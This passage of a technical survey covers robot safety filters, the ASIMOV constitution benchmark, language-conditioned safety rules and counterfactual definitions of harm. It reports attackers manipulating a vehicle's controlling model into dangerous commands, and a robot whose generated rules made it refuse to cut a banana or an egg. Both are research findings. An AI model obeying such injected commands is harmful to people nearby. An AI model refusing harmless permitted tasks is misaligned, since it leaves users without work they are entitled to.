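| An ordinary world model | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| A world model also trained on the safety labels | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| A separate encoder trained only on the safety labels | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The first filter could not detect the block but still met the 2% limit, because the block caused only a small share of all hazards. An evaluator who checked only the overall rate would have passed it. Evaluators therefore need to count errors separately for each kind of hazard, which takes a lot of testing. By the rule of three, they would need to test a filter on about 300 hazardous actions of one kind, without a miss, to show that it misses fewer than 1% of that kind.

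The share of safe actions refused also matters, because a filter can meet almost any limit on missed failures by refusing nearly everything. The ball reached 39% of the goals it could have reached with the first filter and 72% with the third. Kim and colleagues found the same problem with their opaque bottle. After calibration, a camera-only filter and one with a touch sensor each let through 14% of spills, close to the target of 12%. When the bottle was empty, the camera-only filter let the arm tip it in only 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with the touch sensor.

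Before testing a filter, an evaluator can check whether its sensors supply the information needed to judge safety. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output and estimated how much of the uncertainty about the safety label it removed. For the hot wax, it removed 22% with the ordinary camera and 80% with the infrared camera. The corresponding accuracies, 87% and 97%, would have been misleading because a classifier can score well by getting the common safe cases right.

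Nobody labels the robot's camera images once it is in use, but an operator can still record how far each prediction differs from what the cameras then show, as Cao and Bansal's filter does. A rising error suggests that the world model no longer predicts the robot's surroundings accurately, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the labels. If the labellers overlooked sweets that slid out underneath the bag, the model could predict every such spill correctly and the filter would still allow it, until somebody looked under the bag.

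## Writing safety rules in ordinary language

The robot arm needed hand-labelled images to learn what counts as a spill, though a person can state the rule in four words, "Don't spill the sweets." People imagined governing robots with rules like this long before anyone could build such a filter. In his 1942 story "Runaround", Isaac Asimov set out three laws for robots. A robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two.

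The laws go wrong in that same story. A robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch fuel on Mercury but detects danger at the fuel pool and ends up running in circles around it, because the laws work more like weights that can cancel each other out than like strict priorities. Speedy stops circling only when a human walks into the same danger and the first law takes over. Under the strict priorities of a rulebook, Speedy would have fetched the fuel, because obeying orders ranks above self-protection.

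*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes a more basic objection, which roboticists gave in 2009 when asked about building the laws into real machines: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" An engineer with only a sentence to work from had no failure set and no margin to calculate.

### How a model checks an instruction against a rule

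A *vision-language model* is a neural network that takes in text and images and produces text. Because it has learned from a huge amount of human writing, it can often identify a lit stove in an empty kitchen as a fire risk without a definition of "fire risk". Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such models to apply a *constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary language, to a robot's situation.

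The method needs no conventional programming. The engineer gives the model the text of the constitution, followed by a camera image, a description of the situation and a proposed instruction, and asks whether the instruction violates the constitution. In one example, the instruction was for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. The model answered that this was a violation, cited the rule about hazards involving fire or electricity, and suggested turning off the stove first.

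This check screens instructions, much as a safety filter screens movements. Sermanet and colleagues propose running it in a separate "safety brain" before each instruction reaches the robot's body, although they did not build the whole system. A reachability filter computes whether the robot can still avoid a failure. The model instead gives a judgement, so the researchers had to find out how often people would agree with it.

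### Questions from photographs and hospital reports

The researchers generated dangerous scenes from ordinary ones, because nobody can stage thousands of real accidents to test a robot. They started with images from robots and from people wearing head-mounted cameras at home and in offices. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. For example, a demolition robot may pick up the chainsaw to cut a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the dinner table should leave it alone.

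A second set of questions came from US hospital records. Emergency departments at about 100 hospitals report injuries to a national database, with short notes such as one about a 32-year-old man who stepped on a nail. The researchers had a model turn reports from 2023 into scenarios with safer and riskier actions. In one, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the question is whether forgetting to use the guard is undesirable. To make questions harder, the model added facts intended to reverse the answer, such as details about the stability of a lawnmower on a steep slope. A third set contained ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction.

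The researchers called the collection the ASIMOV benchmark. People gave its test questions 1,140 labels, judging whether an instruction was *undesirable*. This is broader than unsafe, since people can dislike an instruction that would injure nobody. A score is therefore the share of answers that match people's preferences, and nobody has shown how closely it corresponds to injuries in real homes.

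### Generating, merging and amending the rules

While writing the questions, a model also wrote rules that would prevent each bad outcome. For the chainsaw picture, it wrote "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." Thousands of pictures lead to thousands of rules, many nearly identical. The researchers tried picking rules at random and having a model summarise them, but got the best results from merging, in which a program goes through the list and adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict.

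A model then amends the rules. It invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no more problems or reaches a set number of rounds. For instance, a robot surgeon that strictly obeyed Asimov's first law could refuse a life-saving operation because it involves cutting the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm, which allows the operation. But it replaces a prohibition with a comparison between outcomes, which the robot has to estimate.

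Amending rules makes them longer and more general. After ten rounds, the rules tend to resemble each other. The researchers had no method for finding conflicts across a whole constitution.

### Whether a longer constitution helps

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, testing each in two ways. In the first test, the model applied the constitution normally. In the second, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. Any agreement with people that remains under this inversion should come mostly from the written rules.

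| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal use | Judgement inverted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best constitution beats having none by almost 26 points on average, but over nine tenths of that gain comes from the inverted test. In normal use the gain is only 4 points. The average is also a harsh measure of a model without a constitution. If such a model obeyed the inversion perfectly, it would reverse every answer and score 16.4% instead of 83.6%, so its average would be 50% however good its judgement was. The researchers note that this model was also at a disadvantage because they had to ask it whether the instruction was undesirable,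 a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule.

Comparing constitutions with each other avoids both problems. The researchers list scores for 35 constitutions, not counting two nearly empty ones that served as controls. Grouping the 35 by length gives the following averages.

| Length in characters | Constitutions | Normal use | Judgement inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 11 | 85.5% | 61.8% |
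| 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 | 84.4% | 66.9% |
| Over 10,000 | 14 | 85.6% | 74.4% |

The length of the constitution made no difference in normal use. "Do no harm" alone scored 86.3%, presumably because the model had already learned what people regard as harmful. The model did nearly 13 points better with the longest constitutions than with the shortest when its judgement was inverted. Detail therefore seems to help mainly when the model's own judgement is bad, since a model can check a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" without deciding whether leaving would be good.

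Length only roughly predicts a score, though. Two short rules about what most people would want, amended ten times to 1,312 characters, averaged 79.9%. A set of 128 generated rules, nearly ten times as long, averaged 74.5% before amendment. Five rounds of amendment raised one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, because the margin of error with 1,140 labels is about 2 points either way. Chance also probably inflated the highest of the 339 scores a little.

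For most purposes the 32 rules look like the better choice. They score 2 points less than the winner but are 24 times shorter. At ordinary reading speed, a person could review them in under ten minutes but would need more than three hours for the winner. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit a constitution before any robot uses it, which isn't realistic if the text is too long for people to finish.

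### Bad judgement in practice

A model with inverted values that still obeys its constitution is an artificial example of bad judgement, because an attacker who tricks the model may also get it to ignore the constitution. The researchers therefore tried a more realistic case, using seven dangerous driving commands from an earlier study in which attackers had manipulated the model controlling a vehicle. A second model, which the attackers had not reached, checked each command against the camera images.

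The checker caught five of the seven dangerous commands when it was given a plain question and no constitution. It caught all seven when the researchers told it to reason step by step and to ignore claims that the situation was only a game or a simulation. It also caught all seven with one constitution of 24 amended rules and without these extra instructions. But the test included no safe commands, so a checker that refused everything would also have had a perfect score. The test is better evidence for having a separate checker than for any particular set of rules.

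Written rules can also worsen a sensible model's judgment. In a live video demonstration, the model refused to let somebody cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it considered the egg a living thing. One generated rule prohibited the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a hospital ward but would make a household robot nearly useless.

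Companies that write rules for general-purpose AI models have also had to choose between detail and judgement. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI intended an earlier version of its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, to cover every reason for refusing a request. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganised the document around five values and dropped much of its detailed style guidance, because more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. Similarly, *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaced Anthropic's list of standalone principles with explanations of why its model should act in certain ways. Both companies kept firm limits. Anthropic has some fixed rules for especially high-stakes cases, and generally ranks not undermining human oversight above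 its other aims for the model, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This fits the ASIMOV results, in which general principles worked well only when the model's judgement was sound.

### Newer models and harder tests

Six months after the first study, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, and tested newer models than Gemini 1.5 Pro, namely GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Given a written scenario, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, these models correctly named the most likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate at predicting the effects of an action. The best scores were 74% for judging whether an action would remove, reduce or increase the risk, and 66% for judging how severe an injury was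 likely afterwards.

The models also did worse when they had to watch the danger instead of reading about it. On short videos, accuracy at recognising risks fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, and by less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one task, the models had to identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury, which is the moment before the state becomes doomed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 seconds on average, and came within half a second in 56% of the videos. For the car at 30 km/h, a 0.75-second error would use up most of its stopping distance.

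Models did worst on rules about the robot's own body. Each model was given a picture and a rule, such as a ban on lifting anything over 20 kg, and asked to point to the objects it could safely handle. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, where a violation means pointing to at least one forbidden object. The 20 kg limit is exact, but the picture doesn't show how much the objects weigh, so the model has to guess.

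Models committed fewer violations when they reasoned more before answering. This helped smaller models most, and a robot may need a small model to run its safety checks on board. The researchers also trained a robotics model on 200 examples in which it listed every object in the picture and marked each as allowed or forbidden before pointing. After this training, it had a lower violation rate than any of the major models, and its reasoning was half as long. This suggests that the violations happened partly because models had too little training in checking objects one by one.

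Scores have continued to rise. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* reports that Google's robotics models beat its general model Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% on written injury scenarios and 10% on videos. In July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* announced significant further gains in following safety instructions and in a test about being near people. But *EmbodiSafety* (November 2026), a benchmark, found safety deficiencies across sixteen models. It requires a model to identify the risk, choose the right kind of response, from carrying on to calling a human, and give a workable next step. A model can therefore fail by stopping for the wrong reason, which a yes-or-no question about danger would not reveal.

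A robot also has to turn a correct answer into safe movement. *STAGE* (2026), a study of how robots carry out instructions, cautions that an agent may pass checks on meaning and still act unsafely because of a perception error or a fault in its low-level control. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that should stop work when a person enters their area, but adds that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". An engineer who wants a dependable limit on movement therefore has to translate the written rule into a constraint that a filter can enforce.

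### Turning a sentence into a failure set

One approach is to have a language model fill in a form. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, built a system for a mobile robot that accepts instructions such as "don't go under the standing desk" while the robot is working. GPT-4o fills in the type of rule, the object, a distance to keep from it, and limits on speed and turning. Other networks find the object in the camera images and mark its position on a map. A predictive filter then enforces the rule.

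Suppose someone tells the robot to be extra careful near the stairs, and the model turns this into "within 1 metre of the stairs, go no faster than 0.3 metres per second". If $d$ is the distance to the stairs and $v$ is the speed, the margin is

$$\ell = \max\{\,d-1,\ 0.3-v\,\}.$$

When the robot is 0.6 metres from the stairs and moving at 0.2 metres per second, the two terms are −0.4 and 0.1, so the margin is 0.1 and the robot may continue. At 0.5 metres per second, the second term falls to −0.2 and the state is a failure. The vague request is now an "if … then" rule, like the one about slowing down for a crossing, and a person can read its two numbers and change them before the robot moves.

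The researchers ran five trials of each instruction in simulated homes and gardens. A trial succeeded if the robot followed the rule, hit nothing and reached its goal within 35 seconds.

| Kind of rule | Example | Trials | Kept the rule | Succeeded | Succeeded with collision avoidance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position relative to an object | Don't go beneath the table | 25 | 100% | 92% | 52% |
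| Speed | Move slowly on the carpet | 30 | 93% | 90% | 10% |
| Distance | Keep 0.25 metres from cars | 10 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Two rules at once | Avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 15 | 93% | 73% | 20% |
| Vague intention | Be extra careful near the stairs | 10 | 100% | 60% | 0% |

In most failures, the robot ran out of time because the system marked too large an area as forbidden or the filter kept overriding the route planner. Running out of time is better than breaking the rule, but a delivery robot that gave up on four trips out of ten would soon frustrate hospital staff. The simulation also assumed perfect sensing. In a real, cluttered office, the robot went around the standing desk as instructed, while a version that only avoided collisions took a shortcut underneath it.

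The system offers no formal guarantee, because the filter samples a limited number of movements over a short period. It can also miss an object or misjudge its own position. The form is a larger limitation, since it has no field for a rule like "don't serve peanuts to someone with an allergy". An engineer would have to add one, along with a way to detect peanuts and identify who is allergic. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for laboratory robots, with a richer format for translating written safety rules into checks that run while the robot works. Its dataset is built from 203 laboratory rules, which gives some idea of how much preparation a single type of workplace requires.

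### Giving the sentence to the filter itself

The other approach does without the form. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, extended the filters that learn from camera images so that a sentence is part of the input. A vision-language network combines the images $o$ and the sentence $c$ into one list of numbers, $\phi(o,c)$, and the filter lets an action $a$ through if its learned value is high enough:

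$$Q\big(\phi(o,c),\,a\big)\ \ge\ \epsilon.$$

Whether a movement is acceptable therefore depends on the sentence the user writes. Reaching across a table past a milk carton is acceptable if the sentence is "avoid the wine bottle", but not if it is "avoid the milk box". As with the pictures in AnySafe, the user can change the rule without retraining the filter.

The researchers tested this on simulated robot arms in 50 scenes per task. They also trained a version that received the exact position of every object, to separate perception errors from errors in choosing safe actions.

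| Task and measure | No filter | Filter using cameras | Filter using exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: hit a forbidden object | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: task completed | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Wiping a table: hit a forbidden object | 84% | 72% | 48% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 9% |
| Stacking three blocks: took them in the right order | 0% | 80% | 82% |
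| Stacking three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 52% | 48% |

Stacking went well, considering that the researchers arranged the blocks so that the arm would always start with the wrong one. The collision results are much weaker. When wiping, the arm with the camera filter still hit a forbidden object in 36 of 50 scenes, compared with 42 without a filter. That difference could be due to chance. The arm also left nearly all the dirt on the table. Exact positions reduced the collisions but barely improved the cleaning, so better cameras alone would not fix the cleaning.

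To test whether the filter responded to the sentence or just avoided everything, the researchers put two objects in each scene and named only one as forbidden. The block-moving arm hit the forbidden object 26% of the time when heading for it, and the permitted object 74% of the time when heading for that one, so the filter clearly distinguished between them. With objects that were not in the training data, the figures were 52% and 60%. The gap had shrunk from 48 points to 8, so the sentence had lost most of its influence.

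The filter was also trained to "avoid" objects according to a formula. During training, the researchers defined a collision by the distance between the arm and the named object, which the simulator supplied. They had considered having a vision-language model judge failures instead, which would have allowed rules about spills or unstable stacks. They tested eleven models on 250 images of failures and 250 harmless ones. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures and 95.2% of the harmless scenes. GPT-5.5 recognised 52.8% and 91.2%. Two models classified every scene as harmless, which still gave them an accuracy of 50%.

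At those rates, most alarms would be false in a robot that seldom fails. If 10 out of 1,000 scenes were failures, the best model would catch about 6 and raise about 48 false alarms. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that such models may be useful for labelling training data but are not reliable enough to define a filter's failure set. For now, someone still has to write the margin for each type of rule, and the sentence only determines which object it applies to.

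The two systems also differ in how they deal with a badly worded rule. Tabbara and colleagues told their filter to have the arm grasp a cube of a certain colour when the scene contained only cylinders. In 64% of runs, the arm took the cylinders in the right order by colour. This is helpful if the user got the shape wrong, but a mistake if they meant a cube that somebody had taken away. Feng and colleagues instructed their language model to ask when a rule was unclear. In 60 attempts at filling in the form, it produced a correct rule 52 times and asked for clarification the other 8. For a safety rule, asking is the better response if someone is there to answer.

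## Defining harm by comparison with what would have happened

A robot surgeon following the amended version of Asimov's first law, which tells it to minimise harm, has to compare the patient's condition after the operation with what it would have been otherwise, for example without the operation. Anyone who wants "avoid harm" to be the whole specification for a car or a household robot has to make a similar comparison. The force limits for robot arms don't require one, because they mark the point at which injury begins, whatever would otherwise have happened to the person.

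### A formula for being made worse off

Most philosophers start from the *counterfactual comparative account* of harm, which says that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. To use it, an engineer needs a *causal model*, a set of equations that calculate the outcome from the action and from background factors the action cannot change, such as a patient's genes. The engineer also needs a utility function $U$, which scores how good each outcome is for the person, and a *default action* $\bar a$ to compare with, such as giving no treatment.

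If a system takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\ \max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced for the same person with the same background factors. The probability depends on $y$ because the actual outcome is evidence about those factors. For example, a patient who dies of an allergic reaction must have had the allergy. The maximum counts only the cases in which the person would have done better under the default action, so a gain in one case can't cancel a loss in another. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

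### Two treatments that save equally many people

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A drastic treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

To calculate the harm, they assume that three independent traits determine each patient's outcome. Half of patients would recover untreated, 40% don't respond to the mild treatment, and 20% are allergic to the drastic one.

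| Out of 100 patients | Mild treatment | Drastic treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| Live, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30 | 40 |

Everyone who dies after the mild treatment would have died without it. Of the 20 patients the drastic treatment kills, 10 would have recovered on their own.

An inspector who saw only a patient's final state could not tell these cases apart, because a dead patient is in the same state whatever the cause. Survival rates don't determine how many patients the treatment harms either. In a trial, 80% of patients given the drastic treatment and 50% of those given nothing would survive, which is compatible with any harm rate from 0 to 20%. The rate would be 0 if all the allergic patients were going to die without treatment, and 20% if they were all going to recover. A larger trial would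 not narrow this range, because nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. The 10% figure comes from assuming that the traits are independent.

Like the rule about dark and bright coats, this definition compares two runs. A simulator can show what would have happened to a particular patient in the missing run only if its causal model is already correct.

### Making a system averse to harm

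Richens and colleagues prove that harm and benefit together account for the whole difference in expected utility between an action and the default:

$$\mathbb E[U\mid a]-\mathbb E[U\mid\bar a]=\mathbb E[b\mid a]-\mathbb E[h\mid a].$$

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, both treatments improve on no treatment by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. For the mild treatment this is 0.3 − 0, and for the drastic one it is 0.4 − 0.1. A system that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them. To make it prefer the mild treatment, a designer can subtract a penalty for harm:

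$$V=U-\lambda h.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the system's harm aversion. With $\lambda=1$, the mild treatment scores 0.8 and the drastic one 0.7. In general, the drastic treatment scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$ and doing nothing scores 0.5, so if only the drastic treatment were available, a system with $\lambda$ above 3 would leave everyone untreated. For every 100 patients, 10 whom the treatment would have killed would live, but 40 whom it would have saved would die.

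Statisticians and doctors disagree about whether such a penalty belongs in medicine. According to *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive ($\lambda=0$), while Mueller and Pearl want doctors to give harm more weight than benefit, in keeping with "first do no harm".

A harm penalty differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another example by Richens and colleagues, Alice has an investment whose return averages $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, cancel the investment and return $80 to her, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises the variance of the return never makes the trade, however large the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough, because the variance includes market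 swings that the assistant did not cause. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade when $\lambda$ is about 12 or more.

They also applied the penalty to a published model of doses of the drug aripiprazole. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. A lower dose would reduce expected harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the average improvement in symptoms. The calculation assumes that each patient's random variation would have been the same at every dose, which no trial can check.

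### Why a fixed penalty on bad outcomes is not enough

Telling the system that a death after the drastic treatment is worse than a death after the mild one would give the right choice here without any reasoning about what would have happened, but this rule could fail if the treatments changed. For example, the drug factory might change both recipes, so that the mild treatment now kills 20% of patients through an allergy and the drastic one merely fails to work on some. If the survival rates stay at 80%, new training data will look the same as before, and the system will keep choosing the "mild" treatment, which now harms 10% of patients.

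Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an objective depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome that occurred, some change in how actions lead to outcomes can make the best policy by that objective needlessly harmful, even if the system retrains. Harm is needless when another action would have had at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm.

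The theorem assumes a single decision and no hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome. It also requires a default action and at least two others, and no action's worst outcome can be better than another's best. This last condition is mild, since it would fail only for someone who, say, would rather die treated than live untreated. More importantly, the theorem proves only that a damaging change exists, not that it is likely. The harm penalty avoids the problem only if the system learns the new causal model, which the survival rates don't provide.

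The same gap in the data affects later work. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the penalty to sequences of decisions. In its introductory example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but on average half of the choices leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only at the first stage gives 29 and halves the harm rate.

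To estimate harm rates from real records, they have to assume how strongly a patient's outcomes under the two actions go together. This correlation, $\rho$, cannot be estimated from the records, because each patient has only one of the two outcomes. Under one common assumption about the shape of the data, the harm rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r'-r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2-2\rho\sigma\sigma'}}\right),$$

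where $r$ and $r'$ are the average outcomes of the action and its alternative, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are their standard deviations, and $\Phi$ gives the area under a bell curve. Suppose that surgery is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is then 36% if $\rho$ is 0, 13% if it is 0.9 and 0.02% if it is 0.99. Li and colleagues advise trying a plausible range of values, which is sensible, but a range this wide would leave a regulator with little to enforce.

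The data are less of an obstacle when the comparison concerns a prediction that somebody can later check. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that gives an expert a short list of possible answers. The software does harm when the expert would have been right alone but gets the answer wrong with the list. The aim is to find settings that keep average harm below a limit the user chooses, so harm is a constraint instead of a penalty.

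### A car that swerves into a van

The default action greatly affects the result. Suppose a person steps out in front of the car on the street with the parked vans, too close for it to stop. If the car brakes in its lane, it gravely injures the pedestrian and its passenger is unhurt. If it swerves into a van, the passenger breaks an arm and the pedestrian is unhurt. Each person's utility is 1 if they are unhurt, 0.6 if they break an arm and 0 if they are gravely injured. Richens and colleagues define harm for one person, so the table adds up the utilities and harms of both people, with a harm aversion of 2.

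| Default action | Harm if the car swerves | Harm if it stays in lane | Score for swerving | Score for staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane and brake | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Swerve | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| Approach slowly enough to stop | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | −1.0 |

If staying in lane is the default, the car hits the pedestrian, because breaking the passenger's arm counts as a harm, while sparing the pedestrian counts as a benefit. With either of the other defaults, the car swerves, even though the street, the people and the injuries are the same in all three rows.

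Richens and colleagues let whoever asks about harm choose the default, and show that people usually choose one without noticing. Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping her golf clubs instead of giving them to him, because nobody expected the gift. But if she is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, keeping them does harm him. The actions and outcomes are the same in both cases, but her obligation changes the default.

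Waymo also chose a default when it compared its car in Santa Monica with an attentive human driver. The last row of the table seems the best default for a car's specification, because the designers control how fast the car approaches a gap between vans. If the default begins only when the person steps out, the comparison leaves out any harm caused by arriving too fast.

### Harm as something an action causes

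Some harms leave a person no worse off than they would have been otherwise. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the comparative account the heart attack did him no harm.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, avoid this result by defining harm through causation. In their account, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

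- The person ends up below a *default utility*, a level of well-being that depends on the context, such as being alive and uninjured.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

To test for causation, an analyst may hold some facts as they actually were while changing the action. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he had already died of a heart attack. If that fact is held fixed and the heart attack is removed, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

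The two accounts give different results in a case involving a self-driving car. The car is on a highway and detects a stationary vehicle in its path, 8 seconds away, but its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob far less than hitting the vehicle would have. Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle.

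If the default action is to carry on, the comparative account gives no harm and a benefit of 0.5. On the causal account, the car did harm Bob, because if we hold fixed that the car never hit the stationary vehicle, he would have been unhurt without the fence. Beckers and colleagues add that this was not *strict harm*, because carrying on would in fact have left him worse off. Bob disagrees, since he believes he could have steered around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If the analyst adds "alert Bob" to the possible actions and accepts his claim, the car strictly harmed him. The definition makes clear that the two sides disagree about which actions were available, but it doesn't settle who is right.

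*Quantifying Harm* measures harm by subtracting the actual utility from either the default utility or the utility of the better outcome, whichever is lower. For the fence this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the car had carried on, the better outcome would have been the fence, so the harm would also have been 0.5 (0.5 − 0). A car that only minimised this quantity would have no reason to prefer the milder injury. Counting only strict harm fixes this, because the fence then scores 0. The causal account therefore looks more useful to an investigator asking what hurt Bob than to a controller choosing an action.

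### Treating nobody and harming nobody

The accounts also give different numbers for the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility to that of being cured and compare every available option.

| Option | Harmed, comparative account with no treatment as the default | Harmed, causal account |
|---|---|---|
| Mild treatment | 0% | 16% |
| Drastic treatment | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 0% | 46% |

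The 16% are patients who die after the mild treatment but would have survived the drastic one. The 20% are all the patients the drastic treatment kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway. The 46% follows from the same method and assumptions. Half of patients die untreated, and 92% of those would have survived with at least one of the treatments.

Beckers and colleagues' main objection to using no treatment as the default, shown in the last row, is that a hospital that treated no patients would then count as harming none of them. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline for comparison, not a recommendation. They also point out that people normally judge a medicine's harms against a placebo, and would call the mild treatment less effective for some patients, not harmful to them. Beckers and colleagues respond that if any action can serve as the default,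 the formula doesn't determine whether a person was harmed.

Richens and colleagues offer a counterexample to the causal account. An officer watches a soldier drowning in a river covered by two enemy sharpshooters. One will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if he doesn't. He stays on the bank and the soldier is shot. The officer could not have saved him, yet on the causal account the officer harmed him, because the analyst may hold fixed the fact that the sharpshooter waiting for a rescue never fired. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem about causation in general and set it aside.

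The causal test takes more computation because it requires a search through possible actions and combinations of facts to hold fixed. The search time probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most real cases to need few variables. Richens and colleagues answer that even their model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions, which such a search cannot cover.

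Adding up harm over many people raises another difficulty. *Quantifying Harm* gives the example of a maker of driverless cars that must choose between driving at the speed limit, with one fatal crash in a million trips, and driving at 80% of the limit, with one in two million. Most customers prefer the faster car. To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues allow the calculation to treat very small probabilities as zero. This may describe how passengers think, but it is a poor rule for a fleet, because over a billion trips the faster cars would have about 1,000 fatal crashes instead of about 500.

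### Objections from philosophers

Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved concepts. He considers distinguishing harming somebody from failing to benefit them, as in the golf clubs example, one of the most serious problems. Justin Klocksiem has proposed a solution within the comparative account, and Carlson, Johansson and Risberg replied to it in *Doing Harm* (2023).

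The same three philosophers raise another objection in *Benefits are Better than Harms* (2024). On the comparative account, an act that harms a person can leave her much better off than a different act that would benefit her, because each act is compared with its own alternative. Suppose a passenger ends up at 0.6 after a swerve, but would have been at 1 if the car had not swerved. If the car had braked hard instead, she would have ended up at 0.3, and the alternative to braking would have been hitting a wall, which would have left her at 0.1. The swerve therefore harms her and the braking would benefit her, although she is better off after the swerve. Feit (2022), in *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits*, defends the account by arguing that a group of acts can also harm people together, but Carlson and colleagues reject this defence.

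An engineer can avoid the puzzle by comparing every action with the same default. If the outcomes are certain, a harmful action then always leaves the person worse off than the default would, and a beneficial one leaves them better off. This is close to the view of Alastair Norcross, who accepts only statements that an act is worse for someone than a named alternative. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, criticises that view and defends the ordinary claim that an act simply harms a person. Norcross's version is safer for writing a specification because it requires the writer to state the alternative.

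### Penalties that need no list of harms

Both accounts require a utility for every outcome, so somebody has to know in advance that a broken vase or a blocked ambulance matters. Another group of researchers tried to avoid this by penalising a system for changing what is possible afterwards. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), count the states that an action makes harder to reach:

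$$\text{penalty}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\{0,\ R(s';s)-R(s_t;s)\}.$$

$R(s_t;s)$ measures how easily the system can reach state $s$ from its present state $s_t$, and $s'$ is the state it would be in if it had done nothing. $|S|$ is the number of states.

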